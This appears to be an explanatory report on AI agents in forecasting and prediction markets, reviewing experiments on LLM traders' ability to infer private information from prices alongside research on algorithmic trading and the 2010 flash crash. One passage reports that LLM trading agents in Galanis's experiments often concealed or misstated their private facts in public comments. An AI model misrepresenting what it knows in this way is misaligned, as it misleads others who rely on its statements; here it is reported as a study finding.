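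An AI forecaster's accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to a pool. Vaticinus Research cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues (2026) that better models agree more with the human consensus, and so add less when their forecasts are combined with it. A site that admits bots for topping a leaderboard may be choosing those whose forecasts are closest to the human consensus.

### How platforms treat bots

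Forecasting platforms mostly respond by keeping people and bots apart. In the spring tournament, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them, and hid the bots' forecasts too. Bots may enter the Metaculus Cup alongside people but can't win prizes (Metaculus 2026). ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the market price, though the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire it.

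Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies as separate series, so readers can see where the AI forecasts differ from the community's and decide how much weight to give each. An AI system can still read the community's number before it answers, however. The only way to prevent this is to hide the number until the forecasts are in, which is impossible when a bot has web access and the same question trades on a public market.

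A site that combines forecasts into one figure needs weights that don't depend on how many accounts a bot's owner opens. It can base them on track records, as Metaculus did when it chose ten bots, or use Douven's regression, which would split one forecaster's weight among identical copies. Bots could also stake something on each forecast. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, found that using the stakes as weights predicts about as well as learning the weights centrally.

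## Whether AI traders can combine private information in a price

Averaging forecasts works well when every forecaster has a rough idea of the whole answer, but badly when each knows a different piece, because an average doesn't put the pieces together. A market price can, provided traders infer what others know from how the price moves. Language models would have to make the same inferences if they made up most of a market.

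### How a price can reveal what no trader knows

Suppose a security pays $1 only if a product sells well in all three countries where it is on sale. Each country independently has a 50% chance of good sales, and each of three traders knows the result for a different country. Sales were good in all three. The traders each take one turn with an LMSR market maker and move the price to their own estimate of the chance that the security pays.

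The first trader knows that one country did well and that the other two each have a 50% chance of having done well, so he or she moves the price to 0.25. The second trader infers from this price that the first country did well, since otherwise the first trader would have moved it to 0. The second trader also knows that the second country did well, and so moves the price to 0.50. The third trader infers both results from that price, knows that the third country did well too, and moves the price to 1. The price is now correct, although each trader started with only one of the three results.

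If no trader infers anything from the price, each one estimates 0.25 and the price stays there. The mean and median of their separate estimates are also 0.25. For someone who knows only one of the three results, 0.25 is the best possible estimate, so correlated errors are not the cause. Even if only the third trader ignores the price, it falls from 0.50 back to 0.25 and loses the information the first two had combined.

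For some securities, even perfect reasoners can fail to combine their information in the price. Suppose two traders each see a different toss of a fair coin, and a security pays $1 if the tosses match. Whichever side a trader sees, the chance of a match is 50%, so both accept a price of $0.50. Their trades reveal nothing, though together they know whether the tosses match. This failure depends on the coin being exactly fair. If it came up heads 60% of the time, a trader who saw heads would move the price to $0.60 and one who saw tails would move it to $0.40, revealing the toss to the other trader.

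Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, calls a security separable if no starting odds can produce such a deadlock, where traders agree with a price while the security's value is still in doubt. He proved that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security ends up at the value implied by everyone's combined information, even with only a few traders who each try to hide what they know to profit later. For a non-separable security, some starting odds allow an equilibrium in which the price never reaches that value. Securities that pay in just one combination of facts, like the one on sales in three countries, are always separable.

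The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who watches every trade and keeps revising the odds on the security's value. These odds eventually settle. If they settled while the value was still in doubt, separability means that some trader could expect to profit by moving the price, and could do so in any later round. A trader who maximises profit would take that opportunity, so trading can't settle while the value is in doubt.

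The theorem assumes that traders reason perfectly and agree on the starting odds. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed in theory, and confirmed in an experiment, that markets in separable securities can fail to combine traders' information when some traders are unsure of the odds and dislike that uncertainty. The opening price then affects the final price. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable.

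### Language models with private signals

Galanis put language models in markets much like the three-country example. Three agents traded a security whose payoff depended on three yes-or-no facts about a company's sales, each with a 50% chance of being Yes. They traded in a fixed order through an LMSR with b = 100, for three, six or nine turns in total. Each agent began with £1,000, more than enough to move the price from 0.50 to 0.99, which costs about £391. Before every turn, the software showed the agent its earlier notes, the trading history and how various trades would change the price, so weak arithmetic was unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

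The market had four versions, all with separable securities. The table gives the correct price after each agent's first turn, and the final price if agents use the facts they were given but infer nothing from trades.

| Version | Security pays if | Each agent knows | Actual facts | Correct prices | Final price without inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are Yes | one fact | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
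| Medium | all three are Yes | one fact | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | one fact | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.25 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | the two other facts | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In the very hard version, agents have to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first agent knows that facts 2 and 3 are Yes. In that case the security pays only if fact 1 is No, so the agent leaves the price at 0.50. The others can infer that facts 2 and 3 aren't both No, because the price would then have gone to 0. The second agent knows facts 1 and 3 and also leaves the price at 0.50. If fact 3 had been No, the second agent would have concluded that fact 2 was Yes, and the price would have jumped to 0 or 1. The third agent can therefore infer that fact 3 is Yes. It already knows that facts 1 and 2 are Yes, so it can conclude that the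 security is worthless.

This is a version of the well-known "dirty faces" logic puzzle. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

Galanis used eight models in January 2026, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and two small open models. He formed twelve teams of three, eight with copies of a single model and four with different models. Each team traded in one market for each of 144 combinations of conditions, and a coding error added 44 markets, for a total of 1,772. In April he ran another 576 markets with three of the strongest models then available: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

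The next table shows where the final prices fell. A market counts as right if its price was within 0.10 of the security's true value, undecided if its price was from 0.40 to 0.60, and confidently wrong if its price was more than 0.90 away from the true value. The remaining markets fell between these categories.

| Version | Median price of the correct outcome, January | Right, January → April | Undecided, January → April | Confidently wrong, January → April |
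|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 69% → 81% | 4% → 0% | 6% → 0% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 69% → 100% | 5% → 0% | 15% → 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% → 51% | 8% → 8% | 26% → 19% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 19% → 17% | 38% → 66% | 30% → 10% |

The medium version is weak evidence that agents can combine information. The third agent always traded last and knew that one fact was No, which was enough to make the security worthless. A perfect score required only that this agent trade on its own fact. In January, 15% of these markets still ended above 0.90, so the agents were making basic mistakes that the April models didn't make.

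The easy version requires only a small inference. The April models got 81% of these markets right, and none of the other 19% was undecided or confidently wrong. The average size of their errors is consistent with a price stuck near 0.75, where agents would leave it if they inferred nothing.

In the hard version, agents must infer two facts from two trades. The January median of 0.73 is far above the 0.25 that agents would reach without inference, but Galanis doesn't take this as proof of good reasoning. The weakest teams also drifted to about 0.75 in the very hard version, where the security was worthless. A general lean towards Yes would have produced both results. Each version used only one set of facts, so the experiment can't fully distinguish such a lean from inference.

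In the hard version, the April models got 51% of markets right, compared with 44% for the four most capable January teams, a difference small enough to be chance. They were also confidently wrong in 19% of these markets, slightly more often than those four teams. One possible reason is that other agents misread the first agent's trade. The markets opened at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, so an agent who knew that fact 1 was Yes still had to push the price down to 0.25, which another agent might easily mistake for a sign that fact 1 was No.

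The median makes the January markets look better than they were. Their average squared error was 0.266, worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored. The April models averaged 0.15 overall, but about 0.29 in each of the two harder versions, which is also worse than a constant price of 0.50.

Galanis concludes that in the very hard version, more capable models were undecided where weaker ones had been confidently wrong. That is an improvement for traders, who lose less money, and for anyone who might act on a price of 0.95 when the correct price is 0. But agents would also produce a price of 0.50 if they used their own facts correctly and learned nothing from each other. The three April models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may well solve such a short puzzle.

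### What helped and what didn't

The models' capability mattered most. Galanis measured it with a public index of general ability, on which the January models scored between 7 and 46. Teams with higher scores made smaller errors on average, almost entirely because fewer of their markets had very large errors; their median market was no more accurate. An agent's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own score and fell by about £11 for each point of its team's average score. Human traders show a similar pattern, according to a 2018 study by Corgnet and colleagues that Galanis cites.

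Most agents lost money, with an average loss of £46. An LMSR pays its traders as a group only if they leave the price closer to the truth than it was at the start, so the average loss means that trading worsened prices in some markets by more than it improved them in others. Agents who traded third, and so had the most trades to learn from, made about £20 on average, while those who traded first or second lost money.

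Accuracy did not detectably improve when markets ran longer, when agents were told to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current turn, or when they could post public comments. Theory predicts that none of these changes would matter for perfect reasoners, because the price would reach the truth anyway. In the two harder versions, however, the price often didn't reach the truth, even though the three agents together knew all the facts. Honest comments could have corrected it at once, so the agents in these versions either didn't share what they knew or didn't use what others shared.

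The agents' public comments suggest that they often withheld information. Their private notes averaged about 84 words and their public comments 40. Galanis had another language model judge whether each comment revealed the agent's private fact, hid it or lied about it. Agents were least open in the very hard version, where honesty would have helped most.

Agents also hid their facts at the wrong times. They became more open on turns 3, 6 and 9, the possible last turns of a market, and did so on turns 3 and 6 even when the market ran for nine turns. An agent loses nothing by being honest on its own last turn, but in nine-turn markets the first two agents weren't noticeably more open on theirs, turns 7 and 8. Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents were reacting to numbers in the instructions instead of planning ahead.

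In another 1,728 markets, he told the agents what he had learned from the first set, including which conditions mattered and how capable their rivals were. Accuracy did not improve, and agents hid or misstated their private facts more often. This was a weak test of learning, because the summary gave general findings but no advice on how to read a price. The agents also had no practice, since each market was new to them. A 1990 study by Forsythe and Lundholm found that human markets combine information better when the traders have repeated experience.

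The experiment provides little evidence on whether mixed teams do better than copies of one model. Galanis compares teams only by the spread of their members' capability scores. A wider spread slightly reduced the largest errors but had no detectable effect on the average or median error. The effect of mixing developers remains unknown because there were only four mixed teams and each model was always in the same position. Mixing could help, because different models are less likely to misread a price in the same way, or it could hurt, because an agent might find it easier to interpret the trades of its own copy.

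### When every trader has a good estimate already

Markets can also fail at an easier task. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, told each of ten GPT-5.2 agents how often an event had occurred in a separate, private sample of 200 random trials. The event's true chance was either 5% or 95%. The agents then traded for ten rounds through an order book like those of Kalshi and Polymarket.

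The final price was less accurate than a single agent's own estimate would typically have been. Over 100 markets in which the event was four days away, the price was off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. An agent that reported the frequency in its own 200 trials would have been off by about 1.2 points on average, and the mean of all ten agents' frequencies would have been off by about 0.4.

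The price also became less accurate as trading went on. Some of the error comes from using the last trade as the price, since the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was 1.3 points. But the final price was also 1.6 points away from the agents' average belief, a difference that their trading did not eliminate. Maresca designed the experiment to test whether paying interest on bets helps long-term markets, and found that it did, rather than to compare markets with averages. For information of this kind, averaging the agents' estimates would have been simpler and probably much more accurate.

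### How well human traders do

Human traders are a less demanding standard than Ostrovsky's perfect reasoners. The classic experiment is in Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). A security had one of three possible values. Half the traders learned enough to rule out one wrong value and half learned enough to rule out the other, so their combined information identified the true value.

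Suppose the possible values are 50, 240 and 490, all equally likely, and the true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 expect 270 on average, and those who know it isn't 490 expect 145. Anyone who knew it wasn't 50 would expect 365 and bid accordingly. Nobody offers more than 270, so an alert trader can infer that no one has ruled out 50. The price should then fall to 50. As in Galanis's very hard version, traders have to learn from something that doesn't happen.

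Plott and Sunder found that prices came close to the right value when the security was worth the same to every trader, or when a separate security paid out for each of the three possibilities. When a single security was worth different amounts to different traders, prices combined very little of their information.

In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) reran the two successful designs with four times as much data and a plan registered in advance, but did not find the same strong evidence that markets combine private information. In a later version of the paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they report that a different combination of the original features did work reliably. They call the combining of information in markets "fragile".

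Other laboratory results are no more encouraging. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) measured exactly how much each trader knew and found that less than half of traders' private information reaches prices. In *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) found that prices had no correlation with the security's true value. The prices weren't especially volatile either, so low volatility doesn't show that a price is informative.

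People seem to have trouble for the same reason as the language models. Most can manage only about two steps of reasoning about what others think. Galanis cites a 2015 experiment by Kneeland in which 93% of participants made sensible choices themselves, but only 44% reasoned three levels deep and 22% reasoned four. In a 2001 study by Weber, nearly all participants solved the simplest case of the dirty faces game, but far fewer solved the cases that needed more steps.

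Galanis concludes that language models have roughly the same limit as people. This is plausible, but no people traded in his markets, so he is comparing results from different games with different rules. The comparison still suggests that replacing human traders with language models would not ruin a process that worked well, because human markets were already poor at combining private facts when this took several steps of reasoning.

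### Real prediction markets

Prediction markets with real money have done much better than these experiments might suggest. Maresca cites a 2008 study in which Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls over five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result than the polls 74% of the time, and its prices on the eve of an election were off by an average of 1.33 points. According to Galanis, Diercks and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation and economic growth were at least as accurate as professional forecasts.

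Prices are less accurate when the event is far in the future. In 2013, Page and Clemen examined 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade and found that prices were too close to 50%, by 4.7 to 10.9 points, in markets with more than 100 days to go. One likely reason is that traders don't want to tie up money for months to correct a small error.

None of this shows that real markets solve the three-country problem, because polls and economic data are public, and a few well-informed traders can make a price accurate even if the other traders infer nothing from it.

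Bossaerts and colleagues, who linked better forecasts to a small informed minority, studied markets that ran on the same LMSR formula as Galanis's. They identified the informed traders solely from how they traded, and only those traders earned the profits that informed traders should earn under that formula. If real markets depend mostly on such traders, whether the informed minority keeps trading matters more than whether the typical AI trader can draw subtle inferences from prices. Automated accounts on Polymarket don't look like that minority as a group, since they picked the right side only about half the time in Della Vedova's data, though a few of them may belong to it.

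Traders who learn from prices can also be misled, because a price can move for no good reason. Suppose sales in the first of the three countries were bad, so the first trader pushes the price to 0. Someone who knows nothing then buys until the price reaches 0.25, which costs about $29 when b is 100. If the other two traders see only the price and take it for the first trader's estimate, they will move it to 0.50 and then to 1, although the security is worthless. Traders who ignored the price would have left it at 0.25.

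Real markets are vulnerable to such false signals. In a 2025 field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets, and Galanis reports that the effect was still there after 60 days. Maresca adds that markets with little trading were easier to manipulate. The traders in these markets were human, so neither result shows whether AI traders would correct a false price faster than humans do or follow it further.

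## Correlated trading algorithms on ordinary days

Since computer programs began doing much of the trading in stock and currency markets, economists have studied whether programs that trade alike push prices away from true values. Two of the most detailed studies cover currency trading from 2003 to 2007 and London shares in late 2012. The programs in these studies were much simpler than today's AI agents.

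These studies measure how similar the programs' trades were, not how similar their errors were. If ten traders know that a share priced at £9 is worth £10, all ten buy, so their trades are perfectly correlated even though none of them has made an error. Similar trades can therefore come from shared knowledge or from a shared mistake, and theorists have modelled both. In Martinez and Rosu's model, fast traders who react to the same signal make prices more accurate, while in Jarrow and Protter's model they make prices overshoot.

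### Information or pressure

Economists separate the two cases by checking whether the price change lasts. If it does, the trades probably carried information. Suppose a share trades at £10.00 and several programs buy at once, which lifts it to £10.05. If they reacted to real information that the share is worth more, the price stays near £10.05. If they had no good reason to buy, they only put pressure on the price, and other traders sell until it falls back to £10.00.

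Researchers relate each price change to order flow (buying minus selling by traders who accept standing offers) in the same period and the periods just before it. If earlier buying predicts a falling price, part of its initial effect on the price was temporary pressure.

The test works only if somebody recognises a mistake and trades against it within the period studied, often a few minutes. If everyone shares the mistake, the price stays wrong and the trades look informed. Programs also get full credit in the test for news that slower traders would have brought into the price a few seconds later.

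### Computers and people in currency trading

Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied EBS, an electronic platform where banks and hedge funds traded large amounts of currency. Their data cover euros against dollars, dollars against yen and euros against yen. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer placed each order. Computers began trading there in 2003. By the end of 2007, they were on at least one side of about 60% of the trading volume in the two dollar pairs and 80% in euro-yen.

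Traders kept their strategies secret, so Chaboud and colleagues inferred the strategies' similarity from who traded with whom. Two programs that are both trying to buy can't trade with each other. Suppose that, of all the offers that lead to trades, computers post 30% and accept 40%. The table compares random matching with a market in which computers are often on the same side.

| Who posts the offer, who accepts it | Random matching | Computers act alike |
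|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 42% | 36% |
| Computer, person | 18% | 24% |
| Person, computer | 28% | 34% |
| Computer, computer | 12% | 6% |

The measure R compares two ratios. One is how much computers buy and sell on people's offers relative to computers' offers, and the other is the same ratio for people:

R = (person–computer ÷ computer–computer) / (person–person ÷ computer–person).

Under random matching, R is (28/12)/(42/18), which is exactly 1. In the last column it is (34/6)/(36/24), or about 3.8. In the real data, R was above 1 on more than 95% of days in all three currency pairs, and it was highest in euro-yen.

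R can't show whose strategies are alike. In the last column, trades between two people also fell, from 42% to 36%, because the shares have to add up. A high R could therefore mean that people were acting alike. Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less plausible, because people still did most of the trading and market participants told the researchers that only a few computer strategies were common in the early years.

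R is also undefined in any minute when no two computers trade with each other, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. A 2012 version of the paper reports that this happened in 70% to 76% of minutes. Some of those minutes had little computer trading, but in others the programs may have been too similar to trade with each other, so R may miss some of the minutes that matter most. Chaboud and colleagues filled the gaps with an approximation and found much the same results.

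### When acting alike corrects a price

One of the most common early strategies was triangular arbitrage, which exploits inconsistencies among three exchange rates. Suppose a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 110 yen, so a euro should cost 154 yen. If somebody offers 154.03 yen, a trader can buy a million euros for $1.4 million, sell them for 154.03 million yen, and change the yen back into about $1,400,273, for a profit of $273, or about two basis points (hundredths of a percent). Every program that detects the gap places the same three orders, which make the rates consistent again.

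In 2003 and 2004, a trader could have earned at least one basis point this way in about 0.5% of all seconds during the busiest hours. By 2007, that share had fallen to 0.03%. The share of seconds offering any profit at all fell less, from about 3% to 1.5%. These figures allow for the gap between buying and selling prices but not for fees, so the smallest opportunities weren't really worth taking.

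The decline coincided with the growth of algorithmic trading, but something else could have caused it. To estimate the causal effect, Chaboud and colleagues used the fact that computers' share of trading fluctuated more in the second half of the period. If computer trading closes gaps, larger fluctuations in it should change how closely it and the gaps move together, and the size of that change can be used to estimate the strength of the effect. The method assumes that this strength stayed the same from 2003 to 2007, which is a big assumption in such a fast-changing market.

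They found that algorithmic trading reduced arbitrage opportunities, mostly because computers accepted out-of-line offers that people had posted. This corrected the price, but slower traders lost money on their outdated offers. Opportunities were also rarer when R was higher, so similarity between programs made these prices more accurate.

Chaboud and colleagues also measured autocorrelation, which here means how well one five-second price change predicts the next. If a price already reflects all public information, its past changes don't predict its next one. If changes tend to reverse or continue, some of the movement was noise. More algorithmic trading reduced autocorrelation, this time mainly because computers posted offers that quickly reflected news.

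R had no statistically significant effect on autocorrelation. In the 2012 version, higher R went with more autocorrelation in the two dollar pairs, but this could easily be chance. The data give no good evidence that similar programs made prices noisier, though they can't exclude a small effect. The published paper concludes that correlation did not harm market quality, "at least not on average". That average includes August 16, 2007, when computers sold dollars for yen together and the price later partly recovered.

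An earlier version, from 2009, examined volatility in 2006 and 2007. Volatility tended to be higher when computers did more of the trading, but volatile markets may attract algorithms. To separate the two effects, Chaboud and colleagues used the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which can't respond to one day's volatility because equipping a floor takes months. The estimated effect of algorithms on volatility then became negative. By this estimate, a rise of 1.5 percentage points in computers' share of trading, a typical monthly change, lowered annual euro-dollar volatility from about 6.8% to 6.7%. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but none was evidence that algorithms raised volatility.

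### Where the information came from

The 2009 version also estimated how much of the lasting movement in exchange rates came from each group's trades. In euro-dollar and dollar-yen, human-initiated trades explained about 30% of the variance in returns, and computer-initiated trades explained about 4%.

People initiated about three quarters of the trading in these two pairs, which explains part of the difference. But computers still contributed only about half as much as their share of volume would suggest. In euro-dollar, they accounted for 14% of the variance that trades explained. In euro-yen, their contribution was roughly proportional to their volume, probably because arbitrage programs carried information there from the other two pairs.

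The simplest explanation is that programs mostly spread information from one price to another, while people's trades brought in more of the new information about currencies. If only arbitrage programs had been trading, the three exchange rates would still have been consistent with each other, but all three could have been wrong. The program that copies interest-rate odds into a prediction market also spreads information rather than adding it.

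However, the figures don't cleanly separate human knowledge from machine knowledge. Some programs only carried out large orders for their owners, splitting them into small pieces to move the price as little as possible. Any information behind those orders came from whoever decided to buy or sell, and the program was meant to hide it.

### High-frequency firms in London

*Interactions among high-frequency traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, 2015) uses regulatory records that identify individual firms. It compares how the ten largest high-frequency trading firms and the ten largest investment banks traded the 20 biggest shares on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012. The high-frequency firms did about a quarter of the trading. The banks were the comparison group because they mix many strategies, including some fast automated ones.

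When one high-frequency firm bought, the others tended to buy over the next five minutes, whereas banks tended to sell when another bank bought. In the 2017 journal version, Benos and colleagues report that high-frequency firms' net positions were also more alike than the banks'.

The similarity was statistically clear but very small. The 2015 estimate of 0.22 adds up the effects of each of the ten firms' order flow on the other nine firms' order flow, 90 effects in total. On average, when one firm's net buying in a ten-second interval was one standard deviation higher, each other firm bought only about 0.0025 standard deviations more over the next five minutes. The firms' unexplained order flows within the same ten seconds had correlations below 0.1, so the firms behaved much less alike than ten copies of one language model would.

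To test whether the firms' trades carried information, Benos and colleagues scored how strongly firms traded in the same direction in each share and minute. The score is the number of net buyers minus half the number of firms that were either net buyers or net sellers. If seven firms buy and one sells, the score is 7 − 4 = 3. It ranges from −5, when all ten firms sell, to +5, when all ten buy. They related price changes to this score and to each group's order flow.

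| What increases | Price change in the same minute | Further change over the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency firms' score, by one point | +0.252 | +0.018 |
| Banks' score, by one point | +0.201 | −0.068 |
| High-frequency firms' order flow, by one standard deviation | +0.151 | −0.046 |
| Banks' order flow, by one standard deviation | +0.305 | −0.066 |

The price changes are measured in standard deviations of a one-minute return. About a third of the price effect disappeared within five minutes when banks acted together, but none of it did when high-frequency firms acted together. Benos and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency firms were reacting to the same correct information.

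The last two rows show, however, that for a given score, about 30% of the effect of the high-frequency firms' order flow also reversed. Agreement among several firms seems to have been a sign of information, while the effect of the amount they bought was partly temporary price pressure.

The comparison with banks is also less reliable than the finding about high-frequency firms. When Benos and colleagues repeated the analysis with five-minute intervals, the high-frequency firms' joint trades still showed no reversal, but the banks' reversal was no longer statistically significant. They warn that the months they studied were calm and that firms might behave differently under stress.

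Two studies of American shares also found benefits, according to the review by Chaboud and colleagues. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the flow of electronic messages on the New York Stock Exchange as a stand-in for algorithmic trading. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, and that more news reached prices through revised offers instead of trades. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found in NASDAQ data from 2008 and 2009 that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes, both around economic announcements and at other times.

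### How far this applies to language models

AI agents could do work in markets that closely resembles triangular arbitrage. Suppose a prediction market lists every possible winner of an election, and a set of one Yes contract on each costs 96 cents. Exactly one contract will pay $1, so buying the set earns four cents whoever wins. If thousands of agents spot this and place the same orders, the prices become more consistent, and it doesn't matter that the agents all think alike.

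By contrast, nobody can quickly check a prediction about whether a share will rise over the next month. The three language models in Zhang's panel nearly always called Buy. If many investors followed such calls, their orders would push prices up immediately, but the investors would have to wait weeks to find out whether each call was right.

A bad strategy survives longer when feedback is slow. To measure a strategy's success rate to within one percentage point, its owner needs about 9,600 independent trades. The high-frequency firms in London averaged 201 trades a day in each share, or about 4,000 across the 20 shares, so they could collect that many in two or three days. An investor who makes a new month-long call on each of 24 shares every month makes 288 calls a year and would need 33 years. In practice it would take even longer, because shares tend to rise and fall together, so the calls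 are not independent.

A trading firm can therefore notice small, steady losses from its program and switch it off within days. This removes shared mistakes, since every firm that makes them loses money. Investors who use AI agents get much weaker evidence about their strategies. The developer of the underlying model doesn't bear their losses, so it has less reason to correct a bias in the model's investment advice.

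The test for information is also weaker when feedback is slow. Random price movements grow with the square root of time, so they are typically about 100 times as large over a month of London trading as over a minute. A reversal that is easy to detect over five minutes could be impossible to detect over a month, even with many more trades to study. If AI agents share a mistaken view of a company, their trades could pass a five-minute test even though they moved the price in the wrong direction.

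The older studies also cover markets in which machines traded mostly with humans. At the end of 2007, trades between two computers made up only 10% to 15% of the volume in the two dollar pairs. Human traders could still profit by trading against a program's mistake. We therefore can't infer from these results what happens when 90% of traders are machines, especially if most run on a few models.

EBS's records were useful because they showed which orders came from computers. A broker like Robinhood has similar records for the agents built into its app. Researchers could use them to test whether agents running on the same model buy the same shares at the same time, and whether the price is still higher weeks later.

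## Flash crashes and simultaneous selling

An average over thousands of ordinary minutes can hide the few in which a market breaks down. In a flash crash, a price moves far from what informed traders consider the right level and returns within minutes, with no news to explain either move. In slower episodes, many funds sell the same holdings over several days. Both depend on who is willing to buy when others want to sell quickly.

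### How a price falls without news

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so markets rely on market makers and other intermediaries, who buy from an early seller and resell to a later buyer. They don't want to hold the asset for long, because its price may change. Each intermediary therefore has an inventory limit, the largest net position it will accept.

Suppose a contract is worth $100 and long-term investors buy 200 a minute. A fund starts selling 600 a minute and plans to continue for 15 minutes. Intermediaries buy the other 400 a minute until they reach their combined limit of 2,000, which takes five minutes. Over the next ten minutes, 4,000 contracts have no buyer near $100. If the fund had spread the same sale over 45 minutes, long-term investors would have bought every contract.

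Once intermediaries hold as much as they are willing to, they stop buying and some start selling, so they compete with the fund for the same few buyers. They may also sell to each other, which produces a lot of trading but doesn't reduce their combined holdings. The price has to fall until someone else is willing to buy.

Investors who know that the contract is worth $100 should want to buy it at $95. But few of them watch the market every second, and a sudden fall makes the others wonder whether they have missed some news, so some withdraw their offers to buy until they find out. The fall ends when the selling slows or when buyers have had time to confirm that nothing has happened. All of this can occur without anyone misjudging the contract's value.

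### May 6, 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC (2010), the American regulators of futures and securities, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Before the crash, worries about European government debt had pushed share prices down, and standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time.

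Two minutes later, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule can make a program sell faster when intermediaries trade with each other. If 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, the target for the next minute is 900. If intermediaries trade another 10,000 among themselves in that first minute, the target is 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

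| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
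| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

In the four and a half minutes before the pause, the E-mini fell more than 5%. At the bottom, standing offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Heavy selling was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

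Individual shares then went through a second crash. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices fell too far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, some feared that the data were wrong, that exchanges would later cancel their trades, or that a catastrophe had occurred that they hadn't yet heard about. Many of these firms stayed out of the market. Some orders could then be filled only at stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes that market makers post at unrealistic prices to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. As a result, a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

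Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were priced within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

### How the pause worked

The exchange's pause guarded against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the exchange at the time stopped matching orders for five seconds if stop orders were about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Trading then restarted at a single price set by auction, as it did at the start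 of each day.

A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive while selling can't move the price. Five seconds is long enough for a program, or a person already at a screen, to respond, but hardly long enough for anyone to investigate the news. The price reversed so quickly that the pause probably helped, but one episode can't show that the fall would have continued without it.

### What the fastest accounts did

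Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. From over 15,000 accounts, they classified as intermediaries those that bought and sold all day but held little. Over the first three days, an account's closing position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from the closing one by no more than 0.5% of volume. An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could hold an average of up to 500 at the close, and its position during the day could typically differ from its closing position by up to 50.

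They labeled the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Each account kept its label on May 6 regardless of how it traded that day, so the crash could not affect the grouping.

The 16 accounts did about a third of the trading on the earlier days, yet as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts net. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on May 6, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Intermediaries could not have absorbed the remaining 30,000. Other traders bought most of them. Many of these traders were apparently arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

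Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the intermediaries changed their behavior by relating each second's change in a group's holdings to price changes in that second and the previous 20. High Frequency Traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, and this pattern did not change detectably during the crash. The Market Makers, who normally buy as prices fall, did change their pattern. They kept what they had bought until after the pause, whereas the High Frequency Traders sold part of theirs before it.

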